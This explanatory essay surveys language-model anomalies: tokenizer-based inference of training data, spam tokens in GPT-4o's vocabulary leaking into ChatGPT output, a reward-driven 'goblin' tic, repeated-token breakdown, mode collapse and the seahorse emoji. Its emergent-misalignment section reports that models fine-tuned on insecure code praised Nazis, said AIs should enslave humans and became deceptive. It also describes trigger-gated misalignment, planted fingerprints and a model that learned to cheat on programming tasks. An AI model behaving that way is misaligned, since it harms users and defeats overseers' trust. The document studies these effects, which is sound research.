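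The experiment came from a proposal to detect deceptive models early in training by comparing their responses to strange inputs. One commenter objected that the experiment distinguished base models by differences in their starting values, which may be unrelated to deception. A test for deception would have to ignore such differences.

That sensitivity is useful for establishing a model's ancestry. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) found in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* that models trained on the same data still produce distinguishable outputs. Two models with different fingerprints may therefore have learned from the same text, and a close match is better evidence of shared weights than of shared data.

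Finding suitable tokens doesn't require access to the weights. Waligóra (*AnomaLLMy*, 2024) searched GPT-4's vocabulary through its public interface for tokens that left the model with low confidence in its next token. The search found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies and cost $24.39. A developer could also plant a fingerprint by fine-tuning a model to give a fixed answer to a sequence of under-trained tokens. Ordinary text would almost never contain the sequence, so later fine-tuning on such text might leave the fingerprint intact.

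### What the order of merges reveals

The merge list contains information about the whole sample of text used to build a vocabulary, because each entry shows that one pair was more common than any other at that point. GPT-4o's tokenizer merged a semicolon with a newline in its 52nd step, which suggests that the sample contained a lot of program code.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this into a way to estimate how much of each kind of text the sample contained. Suppose it contains only English prose and code, and the share of code is c. Per million characters, a space followed by t occurs 20,000 times in prose and 5,000 times in code. A semicolon followed by a newline never occurs in prose but occurs 15,000 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, then, in thousands,

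15c > 20(1 − c) + 5c

so code must make up more than two-thirds of the sample. Another comparison might set an upper limit. If pair A occurs 12,000 times in prose and 2,000 in code, pair B occurs 1,000 and 5,000 times, and the tokenizer merged A first, then c must be below 79%.

A real merge list gives a huge number of these inequalities. In general, if αᵢ is the share of category i and cᵢ(p) is how often pair p occurs in a sample of that category after the earlier merges, the merged pair m must satisfy

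Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(p)

for every rival pair p. The researchers' own samples never match the developer's text exactly, so some of the inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and use linear programming to find the shares that make the total violation as small as possible.

They tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. With five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for the best simpler method. With five sources of English text, such as books and web pages, the error was about 1.3 points, presumably because the sources have more similar pair counts. These tests were easier than the real task because the samples used for counting came from the same collections as the tokenizers' training text.

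Hayase and colleagues estimated that the text sample used to build GPT-2's tokenizer was 99% English. They estimated that GPT-3.5's sample was 63% code and that 39% of GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's and added 27,744 from a sample that was, by the same researchers' estimate, 48% non-English.

These figures describe the tokenizer's sample, not the text that the models learned from. A developer may include extra code or foreign-language text in that sample so that later models can handle it efficiently. Hayase and colleagues therefore call the tokenizer a leading indicator of the developer's priorities.

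### Advertisements in GPT-4o's vocabulary

OpenAI introduced a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens with GPT-4o in May 2024. Many Chinese words and phrases had their own tokens, and Chinese readers soon noticed that many of the longer ones came from advertisements for gambling and pornography. Spam sites repeat such phrases many times, just as the templates and log files behind some of GPT-2's glitch tokens repeated certain strings.

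Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had six experts label the roughly 1,660 tokens with more than two Chinese characters. The experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted: 459 about online gambling, 219 about pornography, 47 about video sites, 14 about unofficial game servers and 34 that were odd in other ways. The paper's definition of pollution covers "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" content, so it includes harmless phrases such as "watch online". Gambling and pornography tokens make up 40.9% of all those labelled.

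To check other vocabularies, the researchers fine-tuned a Chinese language model to label tokens with the help of Google search results.

| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and others | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 0.17% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

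People labelled GPT-4o's tokens and a program labelled most of the other models' tokens, but this can hardly explain such a large gap. GPT-4's count of zero is weaker evidence about its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the data may have been clean, but Llama 3 copied GPT-4's vocabulary and has only about 104 long Chinese tokens, so GPT-4 can't have more than that. Its sample could have contained plenty of spam without any long advertising phrase ranking high enough to become a token. Since GPT-4 has no polluted tokens, the six in Llama 3 must be among those that Meta added.

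GPT-4 is more useful as a control for the models' behaviour. Zhang and colleagues asked several OpenAI models to repeat polluted and ordinary Chinese tokens from GPT-4o's vocabulary.

| Model | Ordinary tokens repeated | Polluted tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo (older vocabulary) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7% | 51.7% |
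| o4-mini | 92.6% | 36.8% |

GPT-4-turbo received the same strings in smaller pieces and repeated every one. The strings are therefore not too difficult to copy, and the newer models probably struggle because they receive each one as a single token. On a second task, explaining what the tokens mean, GPT-4-turbo scored 72% on the polluted tokens and 86% on the ordinary ones, while GPT-4o scored 44% and 88%. Some of the phrases are evidently obscure however they are split, so only part of GPT-4o's gap on this task is due to its vocabulary.

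### From a token number to a share of the data

Zhang and colleagues also tried to estimate how much spam OpenAI had collected. Strings with low token numbers were generally merged early because they were frequent. In ordinary text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the 1,000th most common word occurs about 100 times as often as the 100,000th. A plot of frequency against rank on logarithmic scales is therefore roughly a straight line.

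The researchers trained tokenizers on open collections and plotted each token's frequency against its number. The points formed a band, so the researchers fitted lines along its upper edge, middle and lower edge. To fit the upper line, they penalised points above it much more heavily than points below it, which pushed the line to the top of the band. The lines give a likely range of frequencies for a given token number.

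They applied this approach to token 185,946 in GPT-4o's vocabulary, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress, and to three related tokens. From these, they estimated that related web pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. OpenAI hasn't published the true figure, so the researchers tested the approach by adding polluted text to open collections and checking whether the same tokens appeared.

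The estimate depends on two steps that the token number alone can't justify. The first treats the tokenizer's sample as the model's training text, although the two may differ considerably. The second converts a count of strings into a share of pages. Zhang and colleagues describe a Chinese news site in the open collection mC4 where one gambling phrase occurs 67 times among otherwise normal content. If pages like this are typical, a phrase can be very frequent while appearing on few pages.

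A vocabulary entry shows that a string was common in the text used to build the vocabulary, and that text may have been another developer's. It doesn't show that the model learned from the string. A missing entry shows even less, because only strings that were common in that text get an entry.

### Checking what the model learned

The model's vectors and answers can help fill this gap. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, use the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5. That September, a researcher measured the length of every embedding in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens, mostly reserved entries and bytes that valid text can't contain, had lengths of around 2. The longest English embeddings were over 200. Many Chinese advertising tokens were also close to 200, which suggests that they appeared in training, since the embeddings of never-used tokens should have shrunk along with those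 of the reserved entries.

If gpt-oss has separate input and output tables, and OpenAI applied weight decay to all its embeddings, these advertising tokens must have occurred in training. However, a long embedding doesn't guarantee that the model understands the token. The researcher asked GPT-5 to translate 49 of the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings, four times each. It translated 18 correctly every time and failed every time on 19. Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, translated all 49 correctly, so the phrases were translatable.

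For the 18 tokens, this is good evidence that the phrases appeared in GPT-5's training data, because a token's number doesn't indicate its meaning. The 19 failures don't prove that the other phrases were absent, since a model may learn very little about a token that appears only a few times in training.

A correct translation doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on pornographic websites, either. Models did better on phrases that returned more search results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code (rank correlation 0.45). GitHub hosts some spam, as well as lists of phrases for moderation software to block, and a model could have learned the phrases from either. The phrases with more GitHub results may also simply be more common everywhere online.

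### Gambling phrases in Codex and ChatGPT

In 2026 these phrases began to appear in answers to users who hadn't mentioned them. The fullest account is *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告?* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr). It dates the first reports to late January, when developers using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found Chinese gambling advertisements in its messages and code during long sessions. The article says the model was GPT-5.3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.3-Codex until 5 February, so the date or the model may be wrong.

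In February the problem also appeared in OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses. When a developer wanted a GPT-5.2 model to call a tool, it instead wrote a string of gambling advertisements in Chinese and some Thai. Web search was off, and the developer's instructions contained nothing similar. For months, according to 爱范儿, OpenAI's forum staff merged or closed the threads about the problem. On 25 July OpenAI's support team said it knew about the problem and expected a future model update to fix it.

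In mid-August ordinary users began to see the phrases at the end of ChatGPT's conversation titles. The title of one conversation about Sisyphus ended in "entertainment supervisor". By September such titles had become less common and the advertisements had almost disappeared from the answers, but in early October the journalists were still reporting that the problem wasn't solved.

Some users treated the advertisements as proof that they were using a genuine GPT model. In April, someone on the Chinese forum LINUX DO suspected that the service they used to access GPT had been hacked, because it kept producing lottery advertisements. Others congratulated the user on having the genuine model. The advertisements suggest a model with GPT-4o's vocabulary, but gpt-oss has the same vocabulary and anyone can run it. A model with a different vocabulary could also write the same phrases using smaller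 tokens.

After an evening looking for the cause, the journalists hypothesized that a separate, lighter model writes the titles and sometimes fails to produce the special token that ends its output. They think it then has to continue, and picks from tokens whose meaning it never learned, many of which are advertisements. One faulty title supports the first part of this hypothesis. After naming a conversation about a comic, the model went on with a Kannada word for "picture" and then what looked like its private reasoning about the required length.

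The second part is less convincing. The journalists assume that OpenAI removed nearly all the advertisements before training, but the evidence from gpt-oss and GPT-5 suggests that at least some remained. Training also normally lowers the scores of tokens that never occur, so a model that failed to stop should have many continuations more likely than these tokens. The journalists themselves noticed that some of the stray endings were related in meaning to the title, which wouldn't happen if the model chose among meaningless tokens at random.

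Zhang and colleagues assume instead that the phrases were present in the first stage of training and missing from the later ones. On the news site they examined, the advertisements were concentrated at the beginning and end of the text. A model trained on many such pages might learn that advertisements often follow a finished piece of writing. If it failed to stop after a title, an advertisement would be a natural continuation. This could explain the titles without assuming a group of meaningless tokens, though it fits the failed tool call less well. Nobody has tested this explanation, but researchers could do so by preventing gpt-oss from ending its output and counting what it writes next.

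Repeating a token is harder than writing it unprompted, because the model also has to recognise the token in the prompt. A model that had learned where gambling phrases usually appear, but not how to tell them apart, could fail to repeat a particular one and still produce others unprompted. The episode may therefore be compatible with ChatGPT's inability to write ' SolidGoldMagikarp' on request in 2023, even though it looks like the reverse.

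### Reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues tested only open-weight models. For glitch tokens in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, they cite one report each. The GPT-5 report is the analysis of gpt-oss, which does concern vocabulary entries. The GPT-6 report is a bug report on OpenAI's forum whose title describes an "infinite token repetition loop". Models can also get stuck repeating ordinary words, so a loop alone isn't evidence of a glitch token.

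*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a LessWrong post by Hruss, reports that the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash on a new line triggered odd responses from Claude Opus 5. Claude responded with text that seemed to come from a user, such as a personal message or a transcript. When asked why, it consistently answered that the text was part of the user's prompt. When Hruss changed the phrase to "see the math proof below", Claude wrote a proof.

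Each word in this prompt is common, and so is the dash. The better explanation is that the prompt looks unfinished and the model completes it, as a base model would. A similar trigger, a row of spaced hyphens, spread on X on 27 July, and Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026) describes 649 later trials with punctuation. Some replies on X began with a colon, as if the model were continuing someone else's sentence.

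Other users reproduced the effect, but only under certain conditions. One commenter on Hruss's post saw it about 70% of the time, and another saw it nearly every time after turning off the model's reasoning. A third failed in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the API. Some of the early failures came from using the wrong kind of dash, and some users thought Anthropic had since fixed the website.

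Commenters also tried to use the outputs as evidence about training data. Many were conversations about mental illness, flattery or attempts to manipulate an AI, so one commenter inferred that they came from a late stage of training devoted to safety. Hruss replied that people were more likely to post such conversations than recipes, though the conversations did seem more common than usual. The commenter then said they had mostly used the prompt "see the transcript below", which is itself a cue for a conversation. The supposed user messages contained words Claude uses often, such as "genuinely", so they can't simply be copies of what real users wrote.

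## Other oddities and what came of them

The cause of the gambling phrases in ChatGPT's titles is still unconfirmed. OpenAI had more success with another unwanted habit of its models. Researchers have also investigated oddities that involve ordinary words, where badly trained tokens can't be the cause.

### Goblins in ChatGPT's answers

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the company to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

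The words became more common with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* mentions users who saw "goblin" in "almost every conversation". This time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personality settings. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Goblins came up about 78 times as often per response with this personality as in the rest of ChatGPT (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). If the models had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

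The instructions for the Nerdy personality told the model to be playful with language, which could explain some of this. But the habit was growing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI compared the scores of answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

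This didn't explain why goblins also appeared in answers from other personalities, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. The company tracked how often the words appeared during training, both in answers to prompts with those instructions and in answers to prompts without them. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they had doubled from 10% to 20% of answers with the instructions, they might have doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% without them.

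OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then spread the habit. Some of the answers the reward favoured mentioned goblins, and the company reused model-written answers as examples for later fine-tuning, so later models picked up the word from earlier ones. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. They also found other creatures that the models overused, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

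OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and mentions of goblins fell. The drop doesn't show that the model itself changed, because removing a setting that produces two-thirds of the mentions would cut the total by about two-thirds anyway. GPT-5.5 is a better test because it never had a Nerdy setting. Its training began before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, as we would expect if the habit had moved into the training data.

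The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Its April 2026 post doesn't give results for a model trained with these changes or explain why the reward favoured goblins. For GPT-5.5, the company had to add an instruction to Codex to limit mentions of goblins. Outsiders can't check the figures because they don't have access to the rewards, training data or traffic. Still, the explanation applies beyond goblins, so a company that rewards a style in one setting should expect some of it to appear in others.

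### Breaking down over a repeated word

Models that can repeat an ordinary word once may fail when they have to keep repeating it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that after a long run of the same word, ChatGPT and other models drifted into unrelated text, and ChatGPT sometimes wrote out passages it had memorised from its training data. They also noticed that the model's internal representation of the repeated token came to resemble that of the marker at the beginning of a text. They could offer only an intuitive explanation, according to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025).

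Yona and colleagues traced the failure to attention sinks. When a model processes a token, it divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, and the shares must add up to 100%. Often few of these tokens are relevant, and most of the attention goes to the first token in the text, whatever it is, which is called the sink. Earlier work had found that sinks help models write fluently, apparently because they absorb attention that would otherwise disturb the calculation.

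In Llama 2, the main model studied, an attention sink forms in two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token, and then one or two neurons in an early layer detect the mark and add very large values to that token's representation. These values cause later layers to attend strongly to the token.

The breakdown comes from how the first layer recognises the first token. Its attention heads, the units that calculate attention, usually attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so the heads can attend only to the token itself, and the layer in effect detects a token that is alone.

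A long run of identical tokens looks almost the same to this layer. The output of an attention head is a weighted average,

output = Σ aⱼvⱼ

where aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to token j and vⱼ is the information taken from it. If every token is the same, every vⱼ is the same, and the average equals the value for a single token. The position of a token affects the shares but not the values in these models, so it can't prevent this.

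A real prompt also contains other words before the repetition, but their influence fades as the repetition gets longer. If every word gets equal attention, five such words get 33% of it when followed by ten repetitions and 0.5% when followed by 1,000. Yona and colleagues proved that as the run gets longer, the representation of the last repeated token approaches that of the same token alone. The model then treats many of the repeated tokens as if each were the beginning of a text.

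To test this account, the researchers varied the number of repetitions and measured the size of the representations. In four models, the repeated tokens eventually produced values as extreme as the first token's, after 450 repetitions in one model and 4,000 in another. When the researchers switched off the neurons they suspected, the extreme values shrank for the first token and for the repeated tokens, so the same neurons were responsible for both.

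If this account is right, inputs without any exact repetition should activate the same neurons if they cause the same error in the first layer, and Yona and colleagues found such inputs. Keeping the neurons at their ordinary level after the first token should also prevent the breakdown, and it did in the examples they show. The change had little effect on other tasks, with scores on five standard tests across three models moving by between −1.8 and +1.0 percentage points.

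Some parts of the original observation remain unexplained. Repeating certain words in Llama 2 doesn't create a sink, and the first layer works differently in the other models. The account also doesn't explain why the text that follows should come from the training data. Yona and colleagues looked for memorised text in Pythia, whose training data is public, and present a passage about 3D printing that only paraphrases a web page in that data. A model could write something similar about 3D printing without having memorised anything.

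Repeated words produce a failure that looks much like that of glitch tokens, but it happens even with words that training has covered very well, and fixing a token's embedding wouldn't help.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

Researchers at the nonprofit Truthful AI came across a more worrying effect while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They had fine-tuned models on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The examples didn't contain words like "risk", but the models later described their approach to decisions as "bold".

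Next, the researchers fine-tuned models including GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). When asked to rate itself, the model gave the security of its code 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values 40.

The team looked further because of that second number. Jan Betley told his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, about it, and she suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, so the researchers tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, and got dangerous advice, praise for Nazis and the opinion that AIs should enslave humans. Betley called this "a totally accidental finding", and he and his colleagues named it emergent misalignment.

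The model gave clearly misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025), who leads Truthful AI, described several changes to the training data that narrow down the cause.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no mention of the flaw | Yes |
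| Secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user had asked for, with a reason | Almost none |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Almost none |
| Number sequences with associations such as 666 and 911 | Yes, when the question resembled the training prompts |

The answers in the third row still contained insecure code, so learning to write bad code can't be enough to cause the effect. The difference was that the user had asked for the flaw and knew about it. The fourth row rules out the explanation that fine-tuning had just removed the model's safety training, because the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

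The effect also appeared in base models and in reasoning models trained on harmful medical advice. Evans reported that it developed gradually during training. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger, it gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present.

#### Explaining the spread

Evans suggested an explanation based on what kind of assistant would write the training answers. A malicious assistant is more likely than an honest one to hide a security flaw in its code, so each training example makes the model slightly more like a malicious assistant. The model could learn to be malicious only when writing code, but nothing in the data rewards it for behaving well elsewhere.

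A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious, and that a malicious assistant would hide a flaw in 50% of its answers and an honest one in 5%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by ten, so the probability rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. But if the user asks for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would supply it, and the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation, and the real change was much slower, but the example fits the result in the third row of the table.

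In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for something like this malicious character inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Starting with 2.1 million components, they narrowed the search to 1,000 candidates that had become more active after fine-tuning. They then added each candidate to the activity of the original GPT-4o to see whether the model gave misaligned answers.

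Ten components had a strong effect. The strongest was active in ordinary text mainly when morally questionable characters were speaking, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

The increase in the toxic persona component also separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers had ranked the components by how much they rose in nine of the same misaligned models. Adding and subtracting the component is a stronger test because it changes the suspected cause directly.

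If fine-tuning strengthens a general character, other kinds of bad answers should strengthen it too. Wang and colleagues generated wrong advice in eight areas, including law, car maintenance and maths. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of these areas made it misaligned, while training it on correct advice didn't. Reinforcement learning had the same effect, although a reward gives the model far less information than a complete written answer. Some of the reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers produced written reasoning about adopting a "bad boy persona".

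They also mixed good and bad examples in different proportions.

| Share of bad examples | Result |
|---|---|
| 5% | The toxic persona was more active, but tests found no misaligned answers |
| 25% | Misaligned answers appeared after training on health advice |
| 75% | Misaligned answers appeared after training on code |

The component could therefore serve as an early warning. A rise in its activity can indicate a real problem even when a model gives no misaligned answers. The component was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

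The effect was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%, and fine-tuning it on 120 correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove. They add that their search for the cause was relatively simple because they already knew which behaviour to look for.

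#### What is still in dispute

Training data can evidently matter more to this effect than model size. GPT-4o mini hardly showed the effect, which at first suggested that larger models might be more vulnerable. Other researchers later trained models with 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice or similar data and got misaligned answers 40% of the time.

The reported percentages are also less reliable than they appear. Another language model usually judges which answers are misaligned, and Wang and colleagues used a stricter judge than Betley and colleagues did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the cut-off substantially changes the rates for the same answers. The usual score also doesn't distinguish a malicious model from one that has become generally less capable. The paper proposes measuring eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately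 and pairing each harmful training set with a harmless one.

Researchers also disagree about the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that accounts like the toxic persona depend on complicated manipulations and subjective definitions. It instead examines whether the model already represented the training data and the test questions similarly before fine-tuning, which would make the spread less surprising. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found some support for this kind of approach in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). They could predict how well aligned a model's answers to the test questions would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity on those questions beforehand.

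These accounts may be compatible. A model could represent insecure code and malicious advice as similar because the same sort of character produces both. Several groups have reproduced the effect with different models and data, and the dispute is now about its cause.

### The same answer every time

In November 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post by janus, reported that text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3 models, gave nearly the same reply each time it was asked "Are bugs real?" It replied that there was no one answer to the question. The temperature was 1, so the replies should have varied, but the model often gave its most likely token a probability above 99%. The base model davinci gave many different replies. janus called this narrowing "mode collapse", a term already used for image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture.

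A cautious answer to a strange question isn't very surprising, and some loss of variety is desirable. If a model is 80% sure of something, it should say "probably" every time instead of "yes" four times out of five. So janus looked for cases that these reasons couldn't explain. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the base model chose fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, and when the prompt described the roll of a fair die, it favoured the highest number.

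The effect did not appear with every prompt. When janus made the prompt look like a Python session, text-davinci-002 chose more evenly than davinci, and it also gave varied answers to some other prompts. Questions and instructions were the most likely to produce the effect, presumably because they most resembled the model's fine-tuning data, but it also appeared in a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot.

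Raising the temperature did not restore the variety, as it should have if fine-tuning had merely had the same effect as a lower temperature, which was the obvious explanation. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the model soon produced nonsense. To see why, suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 99%, a sensible alternative 0.5%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens the remaining 0.5% between them. At a temperature of 1.9, the sensible alternative rises to only about 1%, while the nonsensical tokens together reach 82%.

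Janus also changed the model's answers partway through and let it continue. Even when the inserted words pointed toward a different ending, the model often returned to the same one, that it was up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus called such endings attractors.

#### The wrong cause

The original title of the post was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and those predictions become the reward. RLHF seemed a likely cause because ordinary training on text teaches a model to match the range of what people write, while a reward pushes it towards whatever scores best. Similar cases had also appeared in models that really had been trained with RLHF. An OpenAI model trained too much towards positive sentiment had ended every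 story with a wedding party.

But text-davinci-002 had not been trained with RLHF. Janus learned this shortly after publishing the post, changed the title, added a correction, and announced the mistake in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had used the same human ratings differently, by fine-tuning the model on highly rated answers. Janus had discussed the effects of "RLHF" on this model with dozens of people for months, and nobody had objected.

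The observations still held after the correction, because none of them depended on how OpenAI had trained the model. Janus had also probably compared text-davinci-002 with the wrong base model. text-davinci-002 was more likely built from code-davinci-002, as the glitch-token comparison later suggested too, but code-davinci-002's random numbers were usually very similar to davinci's.

If RLHF caused mode collapse, a model trained with it should show more of the effect than one trained on good examples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) reports the opposite for OpenAI's public GPT-3 models. Mode collapse was more common in text-davinci-002, which was trained on good examples, than in the models trained with RLHF, so avoiding RLHF was not a reliable way to preserve variety. In some cases, models trained with RLHF were even less certain of their next token than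 base models.

The name has still lasted. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, uses it for a general loss of variety after RLHF or instruction tuning, and links it to the sameness of much AI writing. The site's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* includes "Verbalized Sampling", a 2025 paper on a way to reduce the effect. A later reviewer of janus's post on LessWrong thought its biggest contributions were the phrase and the example it set of open-ended observation, and that the details of the case mattered less.

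### The missing seahorse

In 2025 people began asking chatbots for the seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that GPT-5 struggled to answer and that Claude did little better. The models would reply that the emoji existed, produce a different one, retract it and try again, sometimes over and over.

Many people also remember a seahorse emoji. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, who suggested two reasons why models might share this belief. They could have learned it from people's false memories in the training text or inferred it from the many other sea creatures that have emoji. The organisation that approves new emoji rejected a proposal for a seahorse in 2018.

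*Is there a seahorse emoji?* presents Brian Huang's explanation for the repeated attempts, which a false belief alone doesn't explain. To output an emoji, the model must produce a final state close to that emoji's unembedding. For a seahorse, it seems to combine "seahorse" with "emoji", which would work well if the emoji existed. Since it doesn't, something nearby gets the highest score.

In a small example, the three numbers in each vector stand for "sea creature", "horse" and "emoji", and the final state is (1, 1, 2).

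| Possible output | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |

The model therefore writes a fish or a horse. It then receives that emoji as part of the text, which gives it the chance to recognise the error, but its next attempt runs into the same gap. (Real emoji often consist of several tokens, so the process is more complicated.)

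Vogel supported this kind of account with the logit lens, which applies the unembeddings to a model's state in earlier layers to see what the model would write if it stopped there. The method can show that a combination like "seahorse" plus "emoji" forms before the final layer. It doesn't show that this combination causes the loop, because it reads the model's states without changing them.

This failure is nearly the reverse of a glitch token's. The models had learned too little about ' SolidGoldMagikarp', which was in their vocabulary, whereas with the seahorse the model has learned plenty about what it needs to write but has no output for it. Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, also argues that this isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense. He compares it to a model's trouble with a correctly formed but very rare English word, and thinks that in both cases the model lacks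 accurate information about its own vocabulary.

If that idea is right, models should go through similar loops with other emoji that people wrongly remember, but answer no when asked for one that nobody would expect. In an open model, researchers could add a seahorse token with a suitable unembedding and see whether the model writes it and stops. Until someone tries a range of cases like these, the explanation of the seahorse failure is only plausible, and the evidence for a wider class of failures consists of two examples.

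### Changing the suspected cause

Each of these oddities was easy to reproduce, at least for a time, and people had varied the prompts for most of them. The investigations that led further also changed the suspected cause and checked whether the effect changed with it. Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but altered the request, which removed most of the misaligned answers. Yona and colleagues switched off particular neurons. Both results narrowed down the explanation enough for researchers to predict something new, such as the effect of bad legal advice or of inputs without repeated words.

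Janus tried more variations than most, but changed only the prompt, the temperature or the text of an answer. These tests showed that the effect was real and where it occurred. They couldn't show which part of the training caused it, because every test of text-davinci-002 used a model with the same training. The later comparison with a model that had actually received RLHF was the first to vary the suspected cause, and the result went against the explanation that RLHF was responsible. The account of the seahorse has not yet been tested this way.

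OpenAI's work on the goblins falls in between. Comparing answers to the same task showed what the reward favoured, and the rise in GPT-5.5 fits the idea that the habit had spread through the training data. Training the same model with and without the reward would settle the question, but that is expensive and only OpenAI could do it. Betley and colleagues were also outsiders, but they could test their idea because OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o. Janus had no way to retrain text-davinci-002, but could have presented RLHF as a guess in the title until someone confirmed it.

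## Arguments for and against hunting anomalies

People found most of these oddities by accident or through open-ended testing. Someone could accept every result and still think researchers should spend their time on something else. The case for deliberately looking for anomalies has three premises.

1. An anomaly marks a place where the working account of a model is wrong or incomplete.
2. Open-ended probing finds anomalies cheaply.
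3. Researchers who follow an anomaly uncover causes that nobody was looking for.

Supporters have mostly made their arguments separately. One commenter on Rumbelow and Watkins's post strongly approved because the two were finding ways to break a model, rather than imagining how it would work well, and then tracing the strange outputs to oddities inside it. The commenter called this at least the outer ring of a "security mindset" and offered to look for funding unless someone knew a reason not to. The commenter also admitted not having checked the work in depth, so the praise was for the approach more than the results.

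In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) argued more generally that researchers need to find out what models do before they can explain why. Benchmarks measure performance on tasks somebody has already chosen. A surprising gap between two scores can hint at an unknown behaviour, but someone still has to look at the outputs to find it.

### Whether an anomaly shows that the account is wrong

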